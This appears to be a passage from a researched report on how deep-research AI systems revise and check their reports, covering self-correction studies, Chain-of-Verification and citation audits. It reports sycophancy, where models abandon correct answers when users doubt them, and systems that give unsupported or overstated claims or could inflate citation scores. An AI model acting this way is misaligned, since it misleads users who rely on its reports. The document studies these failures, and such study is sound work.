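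Real revisions can also change claims that no check flagged, which the formula leaves out. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, told five deep-research systems simply to reflect on their reports and revise them. An LLM judge compared the drafts with the revisions. OpenAI's system, running on o4-mini, did worse on 14.9% of the rubric items its draft had covered. That figure counts lost or weakened content, not new falsehoods. The share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell, by 2.4 to 10.3 percentage points on three sets of questions.

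Before revision, 64–80% of the cited claims in OpenAI's reports were supported. The hypothetical check would have improved drafts like these, so real revision must have damaged more claims, repaired fewer or added new ones with bad links. The share of cited claims that were supported fell after revision for all four systems that produced citations. These declines are the most direct evidence that a deep-research system can make its report worse by revising it, although the systems are older than those in use in late 2026.

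### Deleting a claim instead of rewriting it

A system can also delete whatever it flags. For example, a report might have 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the check might flag five of the wrong claims and five correct ones. Deleting all 10 leaves 90 claims, five of them wrong. The error share falls from 10% to 5.6%, but the report also loses five true claims.

Half of those flags were mistaken, but deleting the flagged claims still reduced the error share. Rewriting claims based on a nearly identical set of flags lowered the accuracy of the 90% draft. Deletion is safer because it cannot turn a true claim into a false one. It reduces the error share whenever the check flags a larger proportion of the wrong claims than of the correct ones, however good the draft was. If the check flags the 37% figure and the system can't find the correct one, it is therefore safer to cut the sentence than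 to guess.

Deleting doubtful claims makes a report thinner, and an error rate doesn't measure that loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a method that splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. The method uses sample answers to set the threshold, aiming to keep the proportion of answers with any false claim below a chosen limit. With strict limits, the remaining answers were often empty or contained very little information. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual because it contains nothing false, so they also measured the share of true claims that survived and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question.

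Deleting a sentence can mislead readers even when every remaining claim is true. Suppose a draft correctly states that Company A grew 37% and, in the next sentence, that an acquisition caused the growth. If the self-check wrongly flags the second sentence and deletes it, readers may assume the company grew that much without an acquisition.

### Ten agents that checked their own work

The most detailed measurements of these steps come from computer tasks. Luo, Wei and colleagues studied terminal agents, language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026). They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each on the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. The basic instructions did not tell the models to verify their work.

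To measure detection, the researchers had to know whether the agent's first complete solution was wrong, before any fixes. Three LLM judges read the log of each run, marked where that solution appeared, and recorded what the agent's first check of it found. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that solution on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official grader. In one run, an agent filled the gaps in a mathematical proof and ran a program that tests whether proofs are valid. The program reported an error, so the agent corrected the faulty step and ran the program again. The grader confirmed that the first proof was wrong and the last one was right.

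| Measurement | Average | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Check exposed an error when the solution was wrong | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Check passed a solution that was right | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Solution was wrong when the check reported an error | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Solution was right when the check found no error | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
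| Agent repaired an error that it had correctly exposed | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents almost always checked their work, so a reminder to check would have added very little. They missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions and fixed only half of the errors they found. Average accuracy still rose from 31.93% for their first solutions to 57.34% for their final ones.

The formula shows why such an imperfect check helped so much. The agents detected and fixed about 30% of wrong solutions and raised false alarms on at most 9.75% of right ones. Even if every false alarm had ruined a right solution, checking would have raised accuracy from any starting point below about 76%, and the agents started at 32%. The actual gain was a few points larger than the average rates imply, probably because Luo and colleagues labeled only the first check and the agents found more errors later.

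The low starting point also made the error reports look very reliable. About two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong, so most error reports were bound to be right. If the same checker, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, reviewed a draft that was already 90% correct, only about 40% of its error reports would be right. About 95% of its "no error" results would be right, up from 52%.

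Finding errors and fixing them turned out to be different skills. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%, possibly because the stronger model's remaining mistakes were subtler. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of the errors it exposed, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Across the ten models, the correlation between repair success and final accuracy was 0.98.

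Training can improve how well models check and repair their solutions. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models produce solutions, let a stronger model take over to check and repair them, and trained the smaller models on the successful continuations. The smaller models' accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, though part of the gain came from better first solutions rather than from checking.

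These numbers are somewhat uncertain because all ten models used the same surrounding software, and the LLM judges matched human-reviewed labels only 77–87% of the time on a small sample. Applying the numbers to research reports is a harder problem, because a terminal agent can compile a program, run a test or check whether a file exists, and get a result that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. The agent can still write a bad test, but a good one shows whether the work is correct. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) had already concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available.

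Most claims in a report have no such test. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying a single claim in a technical report can take hours. In that study, PhD-level specialists checked reports in their own fields, with claims whose answers were known hidden among the rest. Working without assistance, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. If a system searches for Company A's growth rate and finds no second source for the 37%, the figure may be false, or the company may have published it only once. So a deep-research system probably detects a smaller share of its errors than a terminal agent does. Its drafts also usually contain fewer errors to begin with.

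## Asking a model to reconsider without new evidence

The simplest self-check is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no new evidence. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three prompts, which had the model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review.

A model asked to reconsider its answer may catch mistakes even without new evidence, because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding one. For example, a model that wrongly calculated 37% growth when Company A's revenue rose from $63 million to $100 million can multiply $63 million by 1.37 and see that the result is about $86 million, not $100 million.

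The case against asking a model to reconsider without new evidence is that the same model writes and checks the draft. If it learned the wrong founding date for Company A in training, it will still have that wrong date when it rereads the draft. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that could correct its answer didn't give the right one at first. They suggest that a well-prompted model's first response is already close to the best it can produce. Asking the model to review that response adds no information about the question, but it can push the model toward a different answer.

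### Whether errors are easier to spot than to avoid

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported an encouraging early result. The same model wrote a response, gave feedback on it and revised it, for up to four rounds. The prompts contained examples of specific feedback, such as identifying the loop that slowed a program and suggesting a formula to replace it. Across seven tasks, scores for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

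The gains varied widely by task. When judges compared GPT-4's first and revised replies in a conversation, they preferred the revised ones 74.6% of the time. On a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't change. Several of the large gains were in how much people or GPT-4 liked the output, and a more engaging reply isn't necessarily more accurate. *Self-Refine* is therefore decent evidence for Google's description of self-critique that improves "clarity and detail", but it gives little reason to expect fewer false claims.

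In mathematics, the difficulty was finding the errors. About a quarter of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of them. Madaan and colleagues saw gains of more than 5% when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

That kind of outside help had also inflated the results of earlier experiments on self-correction. The software checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was correct, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains and then took away the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

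| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised once without the key | Revised twice without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense test required almost no ability to recognize an error, because the answer key identified the wrong answers. Each question has five options, so a program that picked a new option at random whenever the key marked its answer wrong would fix half of its errors within two tries. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach about 88%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

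Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost half of its accuracy on this test after one review. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong options that look relevant, which the model can be led to choose when prompted to look for problems. They also tried three wordings of the review prompt. Llama 2 started at 62% in mathematics and scored 43.5%, 46.5% or 58% after its first review, depending on the wording. The least harmful prompt was an instruction to verify the answer and explain.

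A weak first prompt can make revision look useful too. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT's score on the required-concepts task rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt and got 81.8% with no revision. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. For someone requesting a report, this suggests putting every requirement in the original request rather than relying on a review to catch omissions.

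*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024, found that several well-known successes in self-correction relied on answer keys or weak first prompts. It found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction in general tasks under fair conditions. The survey accepts that errors are easier to recognize than to avoid, but only for tasks "whose verification is exceptionally easy", such as writing a sentence with five required words, where the model can look for each word. The main obstacle to self-correction was producing reliable feedback rather than acting on it.

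Newer models show the same division between tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the formula. When the models reviewed their answers, they eliminated about 66% of their errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

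Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, gave a very different result. On its multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, which was not statistically significant. It changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5% but kept fewer than a quarter of its original correct answers, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

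### Whether the checker shares the writer's blind spots

A model can miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. For example, when the benchmark inserted "The answer is 3" as a model's own answer to 1 + 1, the model stopped without correcting it. When the user's message contained the same sentence, the model replied that the answer was 2.

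Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model.

Much of this blind spot seems to be learned from polished examples. The ordinary training conversations that Tsui examined contained almost no phrases that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the training text for reasoning models often contained dozens per example. Adding "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples, many of which included corrections, reduced it by 76%.

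But the inserted errors were ones the models could often fix, and the errors they made themselves were harder. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. That is a minimum estimate of the share of their own errors they knew enough to catch. They missed about 90% even when the errors no longer looked like their own. Missing knowledge plausibly explains many of those failures, so the objection that the checker shares the writer's ignorance is still a strong one.

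### Chain-of-Verification

A model may fail to use something it learned in training simply because the original question didn't bring it out. Chain-of-Verification, a method from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tries to bring out that knowledge with narrower questions. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft. In the paper's example, the user requests politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT's list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
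2. The model writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions from memory, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new version. Trump stays on the list, while Clinton and Bloomberg disappear.

The third step works better when the model can't see the draft. If the model sees a list that places Clinton in New York just before the question about where she was born, it is more likely to answer "New York". The researchers therefore tested a version that puts each question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the answers to the other questions. Another version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft.

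The researchers measured the effect on biographies written by Llama 65B. They used FActScore, the percentage of individual facts in a text that an automated checker finds supported by reference material.

| Method | FActScore | Average number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Check questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
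| Separate answers plus an explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 |

These figures imply that an average draft had about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones, while the best version had about 8.8 and 3.5. It therefore removed roughly half of the unsupported facts while losing about half a supported fact per biography, which is a very good tradeoff. The tradeoff was worse for lists of people by profession and birthplace, where the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

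Dhuliawala and colleagues found that only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. To list politicians from Boston, the model has to recall names from the city alone, whereas in a check it is given the name and has to recall only the birthplace. Checking can therefore draw on knowledge that the same model failed to use in its draft.

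Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. When each question had its own prompt on a harder list task, 22% of the final names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. "How much did Company A's revenue grow in 2025?" is therefore a better check than "Did Company A's revenue grow 37% in 2025?"

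The 2024 survey treats Chain-of-Verification as an exception because a list breaks easily into separate claims. Many sentences in a research report can also be split this way, but the method still depends on what the model learned in training. For very rare facts, the search-based Perplexity AI scored higher than Llama with Chain-of-Verification. A model asked separately about an obscure firm like Company A might answer 22% instead of 37%. The disagreement is a useful warning, but both numbers may be guesses. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest answering the verification questions with retrieved documents, an approach that later experiments tested.

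### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

A user who types "Are you sure?" hints that the model's answer may be wrong but gives no evidence about it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in its FlipFlop experiment. A simulated user asked a question with a fixed set of possible answers and then challenged the model's reply, and the researchers recorded whether the model confirmed or changed it. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges.

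The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Telling the model that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong lowered accuracy about as much as the second wording.

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models had some ability to tell them apart, but too little to raise accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Because about 88% of its first answers were right, it changed roughly nine right answers per hundred questions and fewer than four wrong ones. Accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every wrong answer it changed.

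In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried two challenges on newer models, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They applied each challenge separately to the same first answers. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
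| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected six answers but changed 72 correct ones to incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable after the same question but gave up 93 correct answers when the user told it that it was wrong. A wording that is harmless with one model may therefore not be harmless with another.

This study's result doesn't transfer directly to ChatGPT's deep-research mode, even though that mode moved to GPT-5.2 in the same month. The tested models had no search tools, and Saadat and Nemzer don't report how much reasoning each one did before answering. A research system that reopens its sources when its answer is doubted has a much better basis for deciding whether to change a number.

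Both research teams connect the changes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to favor agreement with the user over accuracy. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of responses, and raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. A model can then learn to apologize and change its answer when the user expresses doubt. Laban and colleagues reduced one small model's loss of accuracy by 60% by training it further on invented conversations.

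Asking a model to reconsider is no safer for factual questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenging models without evidence made them abandon correct short factual answers, while neither challenging them nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned about 42% of their correct answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because any change from a right answer produces a wrong one, while a wrong answer can also be replaced by another wrong answer.

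Repeating the challenge doesn't help either. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 nano was given the same follow-up nine times on mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell from 30.3% to as low as 24.6% with "Think again" and from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong".

A more neutral instruction does less harm, but may still reduce accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same yes-or-no answers about short texts. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forceful instructions to switch answers increased new errors more than they increased corrections.

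### Models trained to review their own work

Much of the early evidence comes from models that answered without long reasoning. Reasoning models often check a step or try another approach before they respond, and in Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot. After an inserted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% of the time with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79.3%.

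*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reasoning models are accurate because they catch their mistakes at the end. The study covered eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 solutions per model. It used another language model to find the first possible final answer in each solution and counted everything after that as reflection.

More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and generally fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when they should have done the reverse.

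These results are compatible with Tsui's because Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a model reached a complete answer. If the model caught a faulty step before then, the correction helped produce its first answer. Reasoning models may therefore be good at catching errors as they work but less likely to overturn an answer once they have reached it.

Training on longer solutions did improve accuracy, mostly by making first answers better. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by 4.05 percentage points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

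*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual steps. When GPT-5 classified the rechecks in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, 85–95% merely confirmed the earlier step. This doesn't by itself mean the checks were bad, since a perfect checker would confirm 95% of a model's steps if 95% were right. The worrying cases are wrong answers that a check confirms, because the reader then sees an error that has apparently been reviewed.

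Telling a model to double-check may add little if it has already reviewed its work. Zhang had Phi-4-reasoning-plus review its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. It corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216. On questions about cause and effect, however, review raised the same model's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. A length limit had cut off many of the mathematics solutions, so the test doesn't show what unrestricted reasoning would have achieved.

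The effect of a second pass was uneven across Zhang's full set of 29 open models, some of which had reasoning training. It lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B made one of the largest gains, rising from 17.4% to 43% in mathematics. But the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 71% on its first answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B's first answers in Zhang's test were therefore probably far from its best, which would make the revision look more effective than it was.

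### Reasoning errors and missing facts

Extra thought can help with arithmetic because the problem contains everything needed to reach the answer, which a factual question may not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes tests of 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search. For most of the models, more thinking time did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce made-up answers. GPT-5 mini made up more answers when it thought longer.

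Whether rereading can fix a claim depends on whether the correct information is in the draft or the model's weights. The draft may already contain the two revenue figures needed to recalculate a growth rate, and a separate question can sometimes get the model to recall a politician's birthplace. But a company's revenue for last year may be in neither place, especially if the company published its accounts after the model's training ended. The system then has to open the accounts to find it.

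## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

A deep-research report already lists the pages that should support it, so reopening them is the easiest way to check it against evidence. For example, if the sentence "Company A's revenue rose 37% in 2025" links to the company's accounts, a checker can open them and find that revenue rose 17%. Claude's CitationAgent also goes through the source documents, but it is documented as a tool for placing links.

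### The four steps

The checker first splits the report into claims, and anything lost at this step is never checked. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a system for writing legal answers with citations, compares its automated checker's results with the labels of two law-trained annotators. The checker flagged 87.5% of the statements that the annotators questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. But the annotators saw only the statements that the checker had split out, so a claim it dropped could not count as a miss. The sample was also chosen so that three-quarters of it had been flagged by the checker. In an ordinary report, where most claims pass, the checker would probably find a smaller share of the problems.

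The checker then pairs each claim with its source. A link at the end of a paragraph may be for the last sentence only or for the whole paragraph. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply such a link to every preceding sentence in the passage without its own link. Many writers use links this way, but if the link was for only one sentence, the others will look unsupported.

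Next, the checker tries to open the cited page. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, including those whose sources won't open. Otherwise, a system could improve its score by citing pages that can't be opened.

Finally, a person or an LLM judge decides whether the page states the claim. This is difficult when the page only partly supports the claim, for example when it gives 37% as the growth in Europe only. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports on 4,649 citations to real sources by three open-weight models answering biomedical questions. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47% and did not support it in 16%. The support rate is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. With a different judge model, the unsupported share was 11%.

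### Citation accuracy and citation coverage

Citation accuracy is the share of links whose page supports the attached claim. Citation coverage is the share of all claims that have a supporting source. Two invented reports, with at most one link per claim, show the difference.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims with a link | 10 | 20 |
| Links whose page supports the claim | 9 | 16 |
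| Citation accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Citation coverage | 45% | 80% |

A reader who tries a few links in Report 1 will be impressed, even though 11 of its 20 claims have no supporting source. A system could even raise its citation accuracy by deleting doubtful links without removing the doubtful claims they were meant to support.

### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited public products as they stood on August 27, 2025. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and You.com in ordinary search and longer research modes, and Gemini only in its deep-research mode. Of their 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website about public debates, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

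Browser scripts entered the questions and saved each answer with its links and list of sources. A language model split the answers into statements and marked as relevant those that helped answer the question. The researchers then downloaded the text of the sources, except for the roughly 15% that failed to load.

DeepTRACE used an LLM judge to compare statements with every source the system had listed, not just the one it had linked, in about 80,000 comparisons. This lets it measure citation accuracy and count unsupported statements, which are relevant statements that no listed source supports. The comparisons also show when a system had listed a supporting page but linked to another. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven links are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. Its "citation thoroughness" is 4/10 because its sources could have supported ten accurate links.

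Two people also judged 100 pairs of statements and sources by hand. Their labels correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Differences of a few points between products therefore mean little. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Product and mode | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
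|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search (GPT-5) | 31.4 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| ChatGPT deep research (GPT-5) | 79.1 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| Copilot search | 65.8 | 23.1 | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 11.2 |
| Perplexity search | 49.0 | 31.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 97.5 | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| You.com search | 68.3 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 19.4 |
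| You.com deep research | 72.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| You.com ARI | 39.3 | 62.9 | 0.0 | not available |

Citation accuracy in the research modes ranged from about 40% for ARI, another You.com research agent, to about 80% for ChatGPT. Deep research more than doubled ChatGPT's citation accuracy compared with its ordinary search, but accuracy rose much less for Perplexity and You.com and fell slightly for Copilot.

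The research modes were overconfident less often, which DeepTRACE defines as giving a one-sided answer to a debate question in very confident language. Perplexity's rate fell from 81.6% to 5.6%. Most of the modes' answers to debate questions were still one-sided, except ARI's. ChatGPT's deep research, for example, mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should have one, and against it when asked why we shouldn't.

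Unsupported statements became much more common in the research modes of Copilot, Perplexity and You.com. The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable than those for citation accuracy. In three configurations, including both of ChatGPT's, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although nothing in their definitions requires this. Gemini's citation accuracy is also uncertain, because it is 50.3% in the paper's results table and 40.3% in the text.

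### Audits from 2026

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent comparison of the products themselves. It collected reports on 40 tasks from nine deep-research systems and scored the quality of their evidence out of 100. ChatGPT with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude with Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Gemini with 3.7 Flash scored 46.1.

The evidence score combines source quality with support for claims, and part of it comes from comparing each report with competing reports, so ChatGPT's score doesn't mean that 86% of its links supported its claims. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the automated evaluator matched their judgments on evidence only 58.75% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five qualities. The 40-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is probably real, but the exact scores are less reliable.

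Onweller and colleagues measured something closer to citation accuracy. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions with the same surrounding software, so their results describe the models rather than the products. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the attached claim just 39–77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 76.8%, well ahead of the newer Opus 4.6 at 54.2%. They call this measure factual accuracy, although it measures whether the cited page supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true.

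In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, and more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. Links have become more reliable since then, but a link that works and leads to the right subject is also harder for readers to distrust.

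Models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute this to models mixing up facts from different pages as material accumulates. If they are right, deep-research modes are especially prone to this error because they can run dozens of searches for one report.

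*MiroEval* (2026) instead reports the share of claims found to be correct. On text tasks, OpenAI's deep research scored 83.3%, Gemini's (with 3.1 Pro) 71.3%, and Claude's (with Opus 4.6) 69.8%. The table compares these audits, but each row uses a different measure, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Audit and measure | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
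| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, citation accuracy, August 2025 | 79.1% | 50.3% | Not tested | 62.1% (Think Deeper) |
| *MiroEval*, claims found right, March 2026 | 83.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% | Not tested |
| Onweller and colleagues, supported citations, models only, May 2026 | 47.7% (GPT-5.4) | 48.5% (3.1 Pro) | 54.2% (Opus 4.6) | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, evidence score out of 100, November 2026 | 86.1 | 46.1 | 69.6 | Not tested |

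None of these audits covers Copilot's Researcher. In a study by the EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants, including Copilot, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Those were ordinary chat answers, so we can't use them to judge how well Researcher's reviewer model works.

### When a system checks its own citations

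Audits check finished reports, but a system can run the same check before it delivers a report. Two experiments give some idea of how well this works.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which six systems received research papers and judged how closely they matched a given question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 wrong claims (81%) but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones (25%), though the sample was very small. Deleting every claim the systems rejected would leave 14, 9 of them correct, raising the correct share from 32% to 64%. At the same rates, in a draft with 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, the check would catch about eight errors and wrongly flag 22 or 23 correct claims.

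The other experiment tested whether having the sources available during revision helps. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revise their own reports with web search turned off. Without the sources, the models' scores on an expert-written rubric rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. With the full text of the cited documents, the scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. The rubric measures overall quality, and the revised reports were more than twice as long as the drafts, so some of the gain may come from added material rather than corrected errors.

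### What the check catches

This check should catch a *misread source* more reliably than any other error, if the checker reads the page carefully. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure, run or statistic. The other six were not in the files. If a report gives 37% as a revenue figure when Company A's accounts give it for profit, a checker that just searches the accounts for "37%" will find it and may pass the sentence. The checker has to confirm what the number measures and which year it covers.

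A made-up figure with a link should fail the check because the linked page doesn't contain it. If the figure has no link, it doesn't affect citation accuracy, and only a coverage check will reveal that it has no source. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the summaries that Google places in search results, 7% of 98,020 claims appeared in none of the cited sources, and a source contradicted 2.7%.

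A judge can fail to distinguish a *wrong calculation* from a correct one. If the page gives only the two revenue figures, a judge that looks for a matching growth rate will reject both the wrong 37% and the correct 59%, while one that treats the revenue figures as enough support may accept both.

The check passes a *wrong source* if the report quotes it faithfully, and separate experiments show that research agents accept false sources. It can also pass AI-generated sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 7.6% of the sources Copilot cited in answers to health questions were AI-generated, compared with 3.6% for Gemini and 2.3% for ChatGPT. An AI-generated page can be correct, but a check that only compares texts doesn't distinguish it from a company's audited accounts.

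A *left-out fact* usually passes too, since the omission doesn't stop the page from supporting the claim.

### Well cited and still misleading

Omissions are most harmful in a report's conclusions, which combine several sources. Singha Roy and colleagues use "smoothing" to describe a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. In one of their examples, the conclusion is that three techniques together will keep a large AI model fast. The sources showed that each technique reduced costs in particular settings, but none had tested the three together.

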